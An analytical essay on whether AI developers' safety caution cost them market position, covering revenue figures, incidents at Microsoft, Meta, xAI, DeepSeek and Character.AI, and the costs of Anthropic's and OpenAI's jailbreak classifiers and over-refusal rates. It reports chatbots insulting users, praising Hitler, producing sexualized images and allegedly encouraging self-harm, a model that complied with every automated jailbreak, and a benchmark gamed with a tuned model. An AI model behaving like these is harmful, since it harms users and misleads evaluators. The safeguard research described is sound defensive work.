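By May 2026 Google and OpenAI each claimed about 900 million users, but Google counted monthly users and OpenAI weekly ones, so Google still trailed in regular use. From October to May, though, Gemini's count rose by almost 40% and ChatGPT's by about 12%. Google's newest models may be helping. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, writes that Gemini 4 Neon has been gaining market share since late November, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

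It is hard to credit Google's recovery to the quality of its models alone, because Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine, its Chrome browser or an Android phone. But Google had the same advantage in 2023, when Bard did not become a serious rival to ChatGPT, so distribution cannot have been enough by itself. Gemini grew fastest once Google's models were about as good as OpenAI's.

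ChatGPT's early launch has therefore had a lasting effect on people's habits, even though its original technical advantage has gone. But it has not ruined Google's advertising business, an outcome its executives had feared. Alphabet's quarterly revenue passed $100 billion for the first time in the third quarter of 2025, and most of it still came from advertising.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue

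Claude never became a serious rival to ChatGPT among the general public, but Anthropic's revenue has overtaken OpenAI's. OpenAI reached an annualized revenue of $1 billion during 2023. Anthropic, which released Claude in March 2023, was at about $87 million in January 2024, according to an investor page by InterCapital. The table gives annualized revenue in billions of dollars. The OpenAI figures up to March 2026 are approximate because they come from subtracting Anthropic's share from You and Bye's totals.

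| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 0.09 | 2 |
| January 2025 | 1 | 5.5 |
| January 2026 | 9 | 21 |
| End of March 2026 | About 30 | About 25 |
| End of July to August 2026 | 65 | Over 40 |
| End of September 2026 | 71 | 50 |
| Latest | 81 (October 31) | 50 (end of November) |

OpenAI's revenue was over 20 times Anthropic's at the start of 2024 and less than two and a half times Anthropic's two years later. Their revenues were about equal by the spring of 2026. The reports behind these figures use slightly different dates, so the exact month when Anthropic caught up is uncertain.

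Early in 2026, Epoch AI compared how fast Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown since each company first reached $1 billion. Anthropic's had multiplied by about 10 a year, with a 90% range of 8 to 12, and OpenAI's by about 3.4. Epoch AI projected that Anthropic's revenue would match OpenAI's in August 2026, with a range from February 2026 to April 2027. OpenAI's revenue was 5.5 times Anthropic's at the start of 2025. At those growth rates, the ratio shrinks by a factor of about 2.9 (10 ÷ 3.4) each year, so it would reach 1 after about 1.6 years, in August 2026.

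The researchers expected Anthropic to pass OpenAI later, if anything, because growth as fast as Anthropic's usually slows down. They found weak evidence that it had already slowed to about sevenfold a year since July 2025, which would have had Anthropic passing OpenAI in December 2026. Instead, Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. Amodei's prediction was closer. In a December 2025 interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic would pass OpenAI within a year.

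Part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in reported revenue comes from counting sales through cloud providers in full, while OpenAI often counts only its own share. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by about 6% to 10%. Anthropic would still have been $19 billion to $21 billion ahead in August.

The two companies' revenues look much closer if OpenAI's is counted by Anthropic's method, which includes partner sales in full. In September, press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Sources later told Axios that this figure counted partner sales this way and was $20 billion higher than OpenAI's own figure. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $71 billion at the end of that month. If these reports are right, customers were spending about the same on each company's models, but cloud partners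 kept a larger share of the spending on OpenAI's models. Since then, Anthropic has reached $81 billion while OpenAI has hardly grown, so Anthropic is probably ahead by either method.

Annualized figures also exaggerate the size of a growing company. Anthropic calculates its annualized figure by adding 13 times its usage fees from the last 28 days to 12 times its monthly subscriptions (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). One busy month can therefore raise the total by billions of dollars. Anthropic's actual revenue from July to September 2026 was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year. OpenAI likewise adds a projection of customers' usage to its subscription income (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

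Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed down. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after 144% in the second. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, of $567 million, mainly because it had to buy expensive computing power at short notice. OpenAI's revenue at the end of November was about 20% below what the company had expected, partly because customers disliked GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 Astra had just tied for first place on Epoch AI's index, so high benchmark scores do not guarantee sales.

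### Money, coding and business customers

Resources explain Google's recovery better than they explain Anthropic's. Without its own chips and advertising profits, Google could hardly have kept improving Gemini for two years while most people preferred ChatGPT. But money was not enough, since Meta was also rich and had not led the index by August 2026. Google also had the researchers, and the merger put them in one organization.

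Anthropic had no such profits and relied on investors, including Amazon and Google. These two companies, among the richest in technology, own large stakes in it and sell it computing power. Anthropic's success then made raising money much easier. In November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is more than eleven times the total it had raised by mid-2024. OpenAI has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. Any funding disadvantage Anthropic suffered by waiting in 2022 has gone.

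Investors were so keen mostly because of software development. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest catalyst of the company's growth. Claude Code opened to the public in mid-2025 and was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That was at most about 28% of Anthropic's revenue at the time, so Claude Code alone cannot account for the growth. But other companies also pay Anthropic to run their coding tools on Claude, so programming's total share of revenue was larger.

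Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in revenue without having the top model on the index. It released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, around the time coding agents became good enough to cause a jump in revenue. The model scored 150 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August and three points behind Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out six days earlier. OpenAI then led the index from December to June, the same months in which Anthropic caught up. Anthropic's customers seem to have valued a model that was especially good at programming over one with the best average across many subjects.

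Selling to businesses made Anthropic's weak position with the public less important. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that business customers who pay by usage brought in $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of the company's revenue. Such customers can test several models on their own work and choose the best, even if the public hasn't heard of it. The number paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* concluded that selling to businesses had been a winning strategy, and noted that OpenAI expected to earn over half its revenue from them by the end of 2026.

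The ground Anthropic gave up among consumers in 2022 was therefore lost for good, but that loss no longer keeps the company small because Anthropic found a different and, so far, more profitable market. A cautious company can't count on that happening again.

Google's main lasting loss is that hundreds of millions of people got used to ChatGPT first. Its models were less capable than OpenAI's for about two years, but probably more because of Google's organization and OpenAI's technical progress than because of safety concerns. OpenAI's delays since 2023 have shortened its time near the top of the index by at most a few weeks or months.

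These recoveries may make delay look safer than it is for developers without Google's profits or Anthropic's rich backers. Anthropic's new position may not last. Much of its revenue comes from customers who can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, while it has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing. If it delayed a model for three months now, programmers could move to a competitor, and most of the computing bills would still be due.

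## How developers that took fewer precautions fared

Google and Anthropic both lost ground to OpenAI after holding back their chatbots. That counts against caution only if less careful developers did better in the same years. If they fell behind just as often, money, chips or talent probably mattered more. Stability AI, which took fewer precautions, won a large audience by publishing Stable Diffusion's weights in 2022, but by 2024 it was so short of money that new investors had to rescue it.

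Microsoft, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Character.AI each released a product without some precaution that a competitor was taking at the time. All of them were careful in some ways. Meta, for instance, had more than 350 people try to provoke Llama 2 into bad answers before releasing it.

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, which ran on the then-unreleased GPT-4, to testers in February 2023 without thoroughly testing it in long conversations. A week later, after the chatbot had begun insulting people, Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for fun.

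Microsoft had some warning about its Bing chatbot's behavior. In late 2022 it tried out an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India, and in November one user there complained on a company forum about a rude chatbot. Microsoft admitted in 2024 that the safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed the trial beforehand.

Microsoft moved fast and released its chatbot six weeks before Google opened Bard to the public. Bing passed 100 million daily users within a month, and about a third of the people trying the chatbot were new to Bing. But the gain did not last. StatCounter estimated that Bing ended 2023 with 3.4% of the world's searches, less than one percentage point more than before the launch.

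The bad publicity did Microsoft little lasting damage. The company stopped the worst behavior within days by capping the length of conversations, and there is no record of serious harm to a user. Most people who wanted a chatbot kept using ChatGPT, and Microsoft, as OpenAI's main investor, made money from that too.

### Meta, from Galactica to Llama 4

On November 15, 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta put a model called Galactica online. Meta had trained it on 48 million scientific papers and other texts, and invited anyone to use it to write encyclopedia articles and summaries of research. Users soon found that it invented references and wrote confident articles about nonsense, such as the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down within three days.

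A private trial with a few scientists would have revealed that Galactica made up references. But Meta lost a possible head start mainly because it promised too much. ChatGPT also made up references and was still popular. Meta had offered Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, while OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a general chatbot, trained it with human feedback and warned that it could be wrong.

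Meta's next models did much better. Meta offered the first LLaMA only to researchers in February 2023, but someone leaked the weights about a week later. Starting with Llama 2 that July, Meta let almost anyone download the weights, and by March 2025 it had counted a billion downloads. But Meta could not take back a model once it was released. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's terms forbade military use.

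Meta published its models' weights from Llama 2 through Llama 4, but this policy does not seem to have determined how good the models were. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 2 was 12 points behind the best public model when it came out. Llama 3.1 was only two points behind in July 2024, but Llama 4 Maverick was 11 points behind in April 2025.

Llama 4 also damaged developers' trust in Meta. The company advertised that the model ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but it had entered a specially tuned version. The version that developers could download ranked 32nd. Two months later, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to run a new AI laboratory. It's hard to attribute Meta's setback to either caution or carelessness about safety.

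In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its consumer chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted that passage from the rules, and a US senator opened an investigation.

### xAI's Grok

xAI started last, so it had the most to gain from speed. Musk founded the company in 2023, and it says it built its first large computing cluster, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored less than three points below the GPT-5 that OpenAI released four weeks later. In little more than two years, xAI had come within a few months of the front.

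xAI disclosed much less testing than its rivals. It released Grok 4 without a system card, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish with a major model, and added one only in August. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, advised xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4.

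On July 8, the day before that launch, Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had just changed Grok's instructions to make it less careful to avoid offending people, evidently without testing the effect properly. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts. But the incident did not deter the Pentagon, which less than a week later announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

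A worse incident occurred that winter, when users of X used Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. Other companies' image generators had stricter filters against such images, so the precaution Grok lacked was already in use and not difficult to implement.

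xAI has remained close to the front without taking a clear lead. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 on one index of agentic tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). On November 10 Musk wrote that the next version, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months. Opus 5.5 was not even Anthropic's best model by then, since the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before.

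### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was the most successful of the five relative to its cost. The company said the final training run of the underlying model, V3, cost about $5.6 million, excluding research, failed attempts and chip purchases. R1 scored three points below OpenAI's o1, released the month before. Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

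DeepSeek published no safety framework and no tests for dangerous capabilities with R1. When researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on R1 with an automated jailbreak, it complied with all of them. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26% and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 96%, so weak safeguards were not unique to Chinese models. The security company Wiz also found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats.

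Governments reacted more strongly than users. Italy blocked the app, South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from official devices. Most cited privacy and national security, concerns a Chinese company would have faced even with perfect safeguards against misuse. Since anyone could run the weights on their own computers, banning the app did not stop the model from spreading.

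By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had gone from three points behind the best public model to nine points behind, a gap of about eight months at the usual pace of progress.

### Character.AI

The engineers who left Google over its decision not to release LaMDA founded Character.AI, so the company is the closest thing to a test of what Google avoided. They opened their service in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. By March 2023 they had raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation, with little revenue.

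Character.AI let people talk for hours with chatbots that played fictional characters, celebrities or romantic partners, and many of its users were teenagers. The service had no real age checks and at first no separate version for minors. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then sued, alleging that the chatbots had produced sexual content and encouraged self-harm. They included the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had also died by suicide. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story republished by Egypt Independent, reports that the company agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases. No court had decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

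The company added its main protections after the lawsuits. It showed links to mental health services when users mentioned self-harm, and in late 2025 it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In December, a buyer won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million, mostly for a license to the company's technology, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The two amounts add up to about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation.

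Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, writes that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Its computing costs rose with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out, and it was competing with ChatGPT and Gemini for users. OpenAI also faced lawsuits over users' suicides and kept growing, so such lawsuits probably bankrupt only companies that are already weak.

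The people who made Character.AI's early decisions did not face most of the consequences. Google had rehired both founders and bought out early investors two months before Garcia sued. The families also sued Google, which joined the settlements. Google had kept LaMDA from the public partly to protect its reputation, but then associated itself with a company that had released a similar product.

### The AI Safety Index

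Five cases are too few to show whether careful companies do better in general. A broader comparison needs a measure of precaution that covers both careful and careless companies. The best known is the AI Safety Index, published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI.

For the December 2025 edition, the institute used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Eight outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

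Every company got a D or an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that the reviewers found it "jarring" for companies to pursue such systems without a plan.

The table also includes scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). The safety ranks are based on the December scores, and the capability scores come from Epoch AI's data from around the end of 2025. The table leaves out the Chinese company Z.ai, which received a D, because Epoch AI had not scored its newest models.

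| Company | Safety score, July 2025 | Safety grade and score, December 2025 | Safety rank | Best model of 2025 | ECI score | ECI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | C+ (2.67) | 1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | C+ (2.31) | 2 | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | C (2.08) | 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.23 | D (1.17) | 4 | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 4 |
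| Meta | 1.06 | D (1.10) | 5 | Llama 4 Maverick | 132.7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | D (1.02) | 6 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 144.7 | 6 |
| Alibaba | – | D- (0.98) | 7 | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

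where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba each differ by two places and the other three by none, so Σd² is 4 × 4 = 16. The correlation is 1 − 96/336, or about 0.71. Of the 5,040 possible ways to order seven companies, only about 4% would agree with the safety ranking at least this well.

In Epoch AI's later data, GPT-5.2 Pro ranks ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which raises the correlation to 0.75. With the July safety scores, which are available for six companies, the correlation is again 0.71. In each version, the companies with better safety grades tended to have better models.

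### Why the ranking does not show that safety helps

Almost all of the agreement between the two lists comes from the gap between a leading group of three companies and a trailing group of four, so in effect there are only two data points. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the top three on both lists, but in reverse order, so the safest of them has the weakest model. Among the other four, the correlation is only 0.2, and the companies' safety scores are so close together (0.98 to 1.17) that their order means little.

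The leading companies may also be safer because they lead. Safety researchers, outside testers and computing time for experiments cost money, which is easier to raise with a successful model. A leading company also encounters new dangers first and gets more attention from governments and journalists. But wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Meta and Alibaba had far larger businesses than Anthropic and scored lower on both lists.

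The grades partly measure how much a company publishes. Ten of the 35 indicators concern information sharing. One of them is whether the company filled in the institute's questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence from October 2025. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the three companies that did not return the questionnaire, received the three lowest scores. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba failed on safety frameworks because they had not published any. A company's publications may leave out precautions it takes or describe precautions it does not carry out. Still, outsiders can't give credit for work they cannot see, and a company with good test results has a strong reason to publish them.

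Scores can also change quickly. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between July and December 2025, although it still had not published a framework. The institute had changed both the panel and the indicators between those dates, so some of the rise may not reflect changes at DeepSeek. By July 2026, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

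US export rules kept DeepSeek from buying the best Nvidia chips, a handicap unrelated to safety. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem than money. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Its much rougher estimate for GPT-5 is 17 times as many. DeepSeek has said that its models contain less knowledge about the world than the leading ones because it used less computing power in training.

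xAI had plenty of chips. By an equally rough estimate, it used more than seven times as much computing power for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, and still had the slightly weaker model. It might have done better with more careful development, but it was also eight years younger than OpenAI and had less time to build up a research staff.

The five cases are also a biased sample, since people remember fast releases that went wrong. OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT, and it became the most popular AI product in the world. If ChatGPT counts as a release with few precautions, it gained more from speed than the other five combined. But OpenAI was also holding back the stronger GPT-4 for testing at the time, in one of the longest safety delays of the period.

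## What safeguards and refused business cost

A delay hurts a developer mostly before the model is released, but safeguards cost money for as long as people use the model, and a developer that refuses customers loses their payments for as long as it does so. Anthropic incurred both of these continuing costs in 2025 and has published enough about them to allow rough estimates. OpenAI adopted similar safeguards that summer.

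### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had designed them for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, because it did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests related to these weapons. ASL-3 does not seem to have delayed Opus 4, probably because Anthropic had decided to prepare the safeguards soon after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, before it knew whether the next model would need them.

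Half of ASL-3 deals with misuse by customers. Anthropic concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks because it expected an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, so a trick that worked on one question would not be enough. Classifiers blocked dangerous questions and answers, at first only those about biological weapons. The company also offered rewards to people who reported universal jailbreaks and paid outside firms to watch for them on public forums and black markets.

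The other half protects the model's weights, since a thief could run a stolen model without any classifiers. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which are so large that a slow enough connection would give it time to notice a theft. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% that it had expected ASL-3 to require.

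Much of this spending would have been necessary anyway. The weights are among the company's most valuable assets, and business customers expect their suppliers to be secure. Anthropic also made ASL-3 easier to meet. Eight days before activating it, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to the weights, from the threats its security had to stop. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

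### How much classifiers add to the bill

A developer that screens every conversation with a classifier has to pay to run a second model on the first one's inputs and outputs. The developer also has to decide how strict to make the classifier, because a stricter setting catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's safeguards. The researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes examples of both kinds, and the researchers disguise them with translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks before training the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's message. Another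 checks Claude's answer as it is generated, estimates at each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and can stop the answer partway.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and in more than 3,000 estimated hours none found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

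The researchers then built smaller classifiers for chemical weapons alone, with a longer list of harmless subjects. Claude with these classifiers blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. When the researchers applied the same improvements to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the classifiers refused more often, wrongly blocking about 1.74% of traffic.

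An overhead of 23.7% is large for a company that spends much of its money on computing. If a company spends half its revenue on running its models, that overhead takes about another 12% of revenue. Sharma and colleagues still considered the system practical. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, said that the system's costs had "limited the deployment viability".

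The overhead of ASL-3 in May 2025 was probably lower. Anthropic called it "moderate" and gave no number. The 23.7% figure came from guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus 4, so a classifier of the same size would add a smaller percentage to the cost of running Opus 4. Anthropic also did not apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4, the cheaper model it released the same day.

### The cheaper version

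Cunningham and colleagues saved most of the computation by running a full classifier on only a small part of the traffic. As Claude processes a conversation, it calculates a large set of internal values for every token. A linear probe multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results to estimate how harmful the conversation is. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has to calculate the values anyway. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, for instance, a probe would take about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier would take about eight billion, about 21,000 times as many.

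If the probe's score is high enough, the system calls in a classifier that reads the question and the answer together. It then decides by the combined score

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges on to the classifier. The table compares this system with the ones Anthropic's researchers tried before it.

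| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

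Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%. That drop is relative to the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, refusals fell by only about a third, and two of the systems that use more compute refused fewer harmless queries than the final system. The reduction in compute is large by any comparison.

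The cheaper system may also be harder to break, but the evidence for that is weaker. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the separate classifiers' rate, that many attempts would have produced three or four on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

Most customers would hardly notice a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, but biologists and chemists are affected more. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company retrained its classifiers on variations of known jailbreaks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to about 0.5%, but the classifiers wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%. Researchers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption, and Anthropic's staff vetted each applicant by hand.

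Anthropic limited the costs of ASL-3 partly by accepting weaker protection. Its production classifiers were smaller than the ones attackers had tested in an earlier public challenge, and it tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. It acknowledged that this might make them easier to get around. It expected an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most 10 to 20% of days. It also limited costs by interpreting its policy as not requiring measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits".

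### OpenAI's biology safeguards

OpenAI was preparing for the same danger. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) said that the company already monitored all products with frontier models for suspicious biological requests. OpenAI also trained its models to give the general public an overview of sensitive laboratory work without the practical detail. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as "High" risk in biology under its Preparedness Framework. Like Anthropic, it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model was that dangerous.

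OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card describes two layers of screening. A fast classifier checks all traffic for content related to biology and passes what it flags to a slower reasoning model, which assesses whether an answer is safe to show. This is cheaper than running the reasoning model on everything. Anthropic later saved money in a similar way, although its probe screens for dangerous content rather than for a particular subject.

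OpenAI measured errors differently from Anthropic, so the two companies' figures are not comparable. On OpenAI's test data, about 74% of what the fast classifier flagged was about biology. Most of the mistakes at this stage waste computing power without blocking anyone. On a deliberately difficult set of biology examples, about 65% of what the reasoning model flagged was risky enough to block. That share could be much higher or lower in everyday use, because ordinary questions are not chosen to be difficult. OpenAI set both the classifier and the reasoning model to catch as much dangerous material as possible, and accepted that they would sometimes block safe uses.

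Refusal rates also leave out part of the cost. If a biologist asks for a laboratory procedure and gets a general overview, a count of blocked replies would not include the case, even though the biologist did not get what they needed. OpenAI planned to give vetted institutions fuller answers, much as Anthropic exempts some customers.

Within two months, both of the leading American startups were paying for similar safeguards, so the cost of ASL-3 to Anthropic probably gave OpenAI little advantage. Anthropic says its policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, but OpenAI had already worked on biological risks for more than a year and may have needed no encouragement.

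### The work inside Anthropic

Employees' time is harder to measure than computing costs. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the company's own policy. He has written that even moderate protection against jailbreaks required help from many teams with different managers and priorities, and that some of the people involved disagreed about what was dangerous.

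Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude, keep those systems fast and cheap to run, and keep the two working together as each changed. Other employees dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decided who should be exempt. Anthropic also sells Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, so it had to make sure those companies ran the same classifiers and followed the same rules.

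Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without a written policy that made it a priority. But he is unsure whether the result justified the effort. He also worries that the focus on preventing weight theft led the company to neglect ordinary security work that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

In February 2026, when it announced a new version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but it gave no total. Both assessments can be right. Anthropic grew so fast in 2025 that the safeguards clearly did not cripple the business, while Karnofsky mostly questions whether the same people could have reduced risk more by working on something else. If they could have, some of the work on ASL-3 displaced other safety work and did not help competitors.

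Neither Karnofsky nor Anthropic is a neutral source. Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy, so he had a reason to stress the burdens of the old version. Anthropic wanted to show that its approach had worked, and hoped that other companies and governments would copy parts of it.

### Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that were more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country it does not serve. It argued that authoritarian governments could force such companies to share data or help their militaries, and that the companies could use Claude to train competing models.

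An Anthropic executive said at the time that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei later spoke of several hundred million. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $5 billion in August 2025, so a loss of $300 million a year would have been 6% of it. It reached $9 billion by January, so the company was adding $300 million of annualized revenue in less than two weeks. The lost customers' spending might have grown quickly too, in which case the ban costs more now than it did at first.

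The ban counts as caution because Anthropic gave a security reason for it. But a company that cared only about profit might also have refused some of these customers to keep competitors from copying its model, so part of the lost revenue may not be a cost of caution.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department got far more attention. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Early in 2026 the department cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the government's classified networks.

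The contract itself was small for a company of Anthropic's size. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which was about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in January 2026. By the end of March, that revenue had reached about $30 billion, and $100 million was about a third of 1% of it.

The label threatened to do much more damage, because companies that work for the military might also have to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and in March its executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. They needed to show serious harm, so they had an incentive to describe a bad outcome. Anthropic kept growing quickly despite the dispute, though some government suppliers may have left, or never signed up, without visibly slowing its growth.

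The refusal also brought in new users. Within days, Claude topped the download charts in Apple's App Store. Downloads are free, so the surge raised revenue only if new users subscribed. At $20 a month, about 420,000 new subscribers would bring in $100 million a year, before the cost of serving them. The most popular app in the store could plausibly attract that many, but even that would be a minor gain for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

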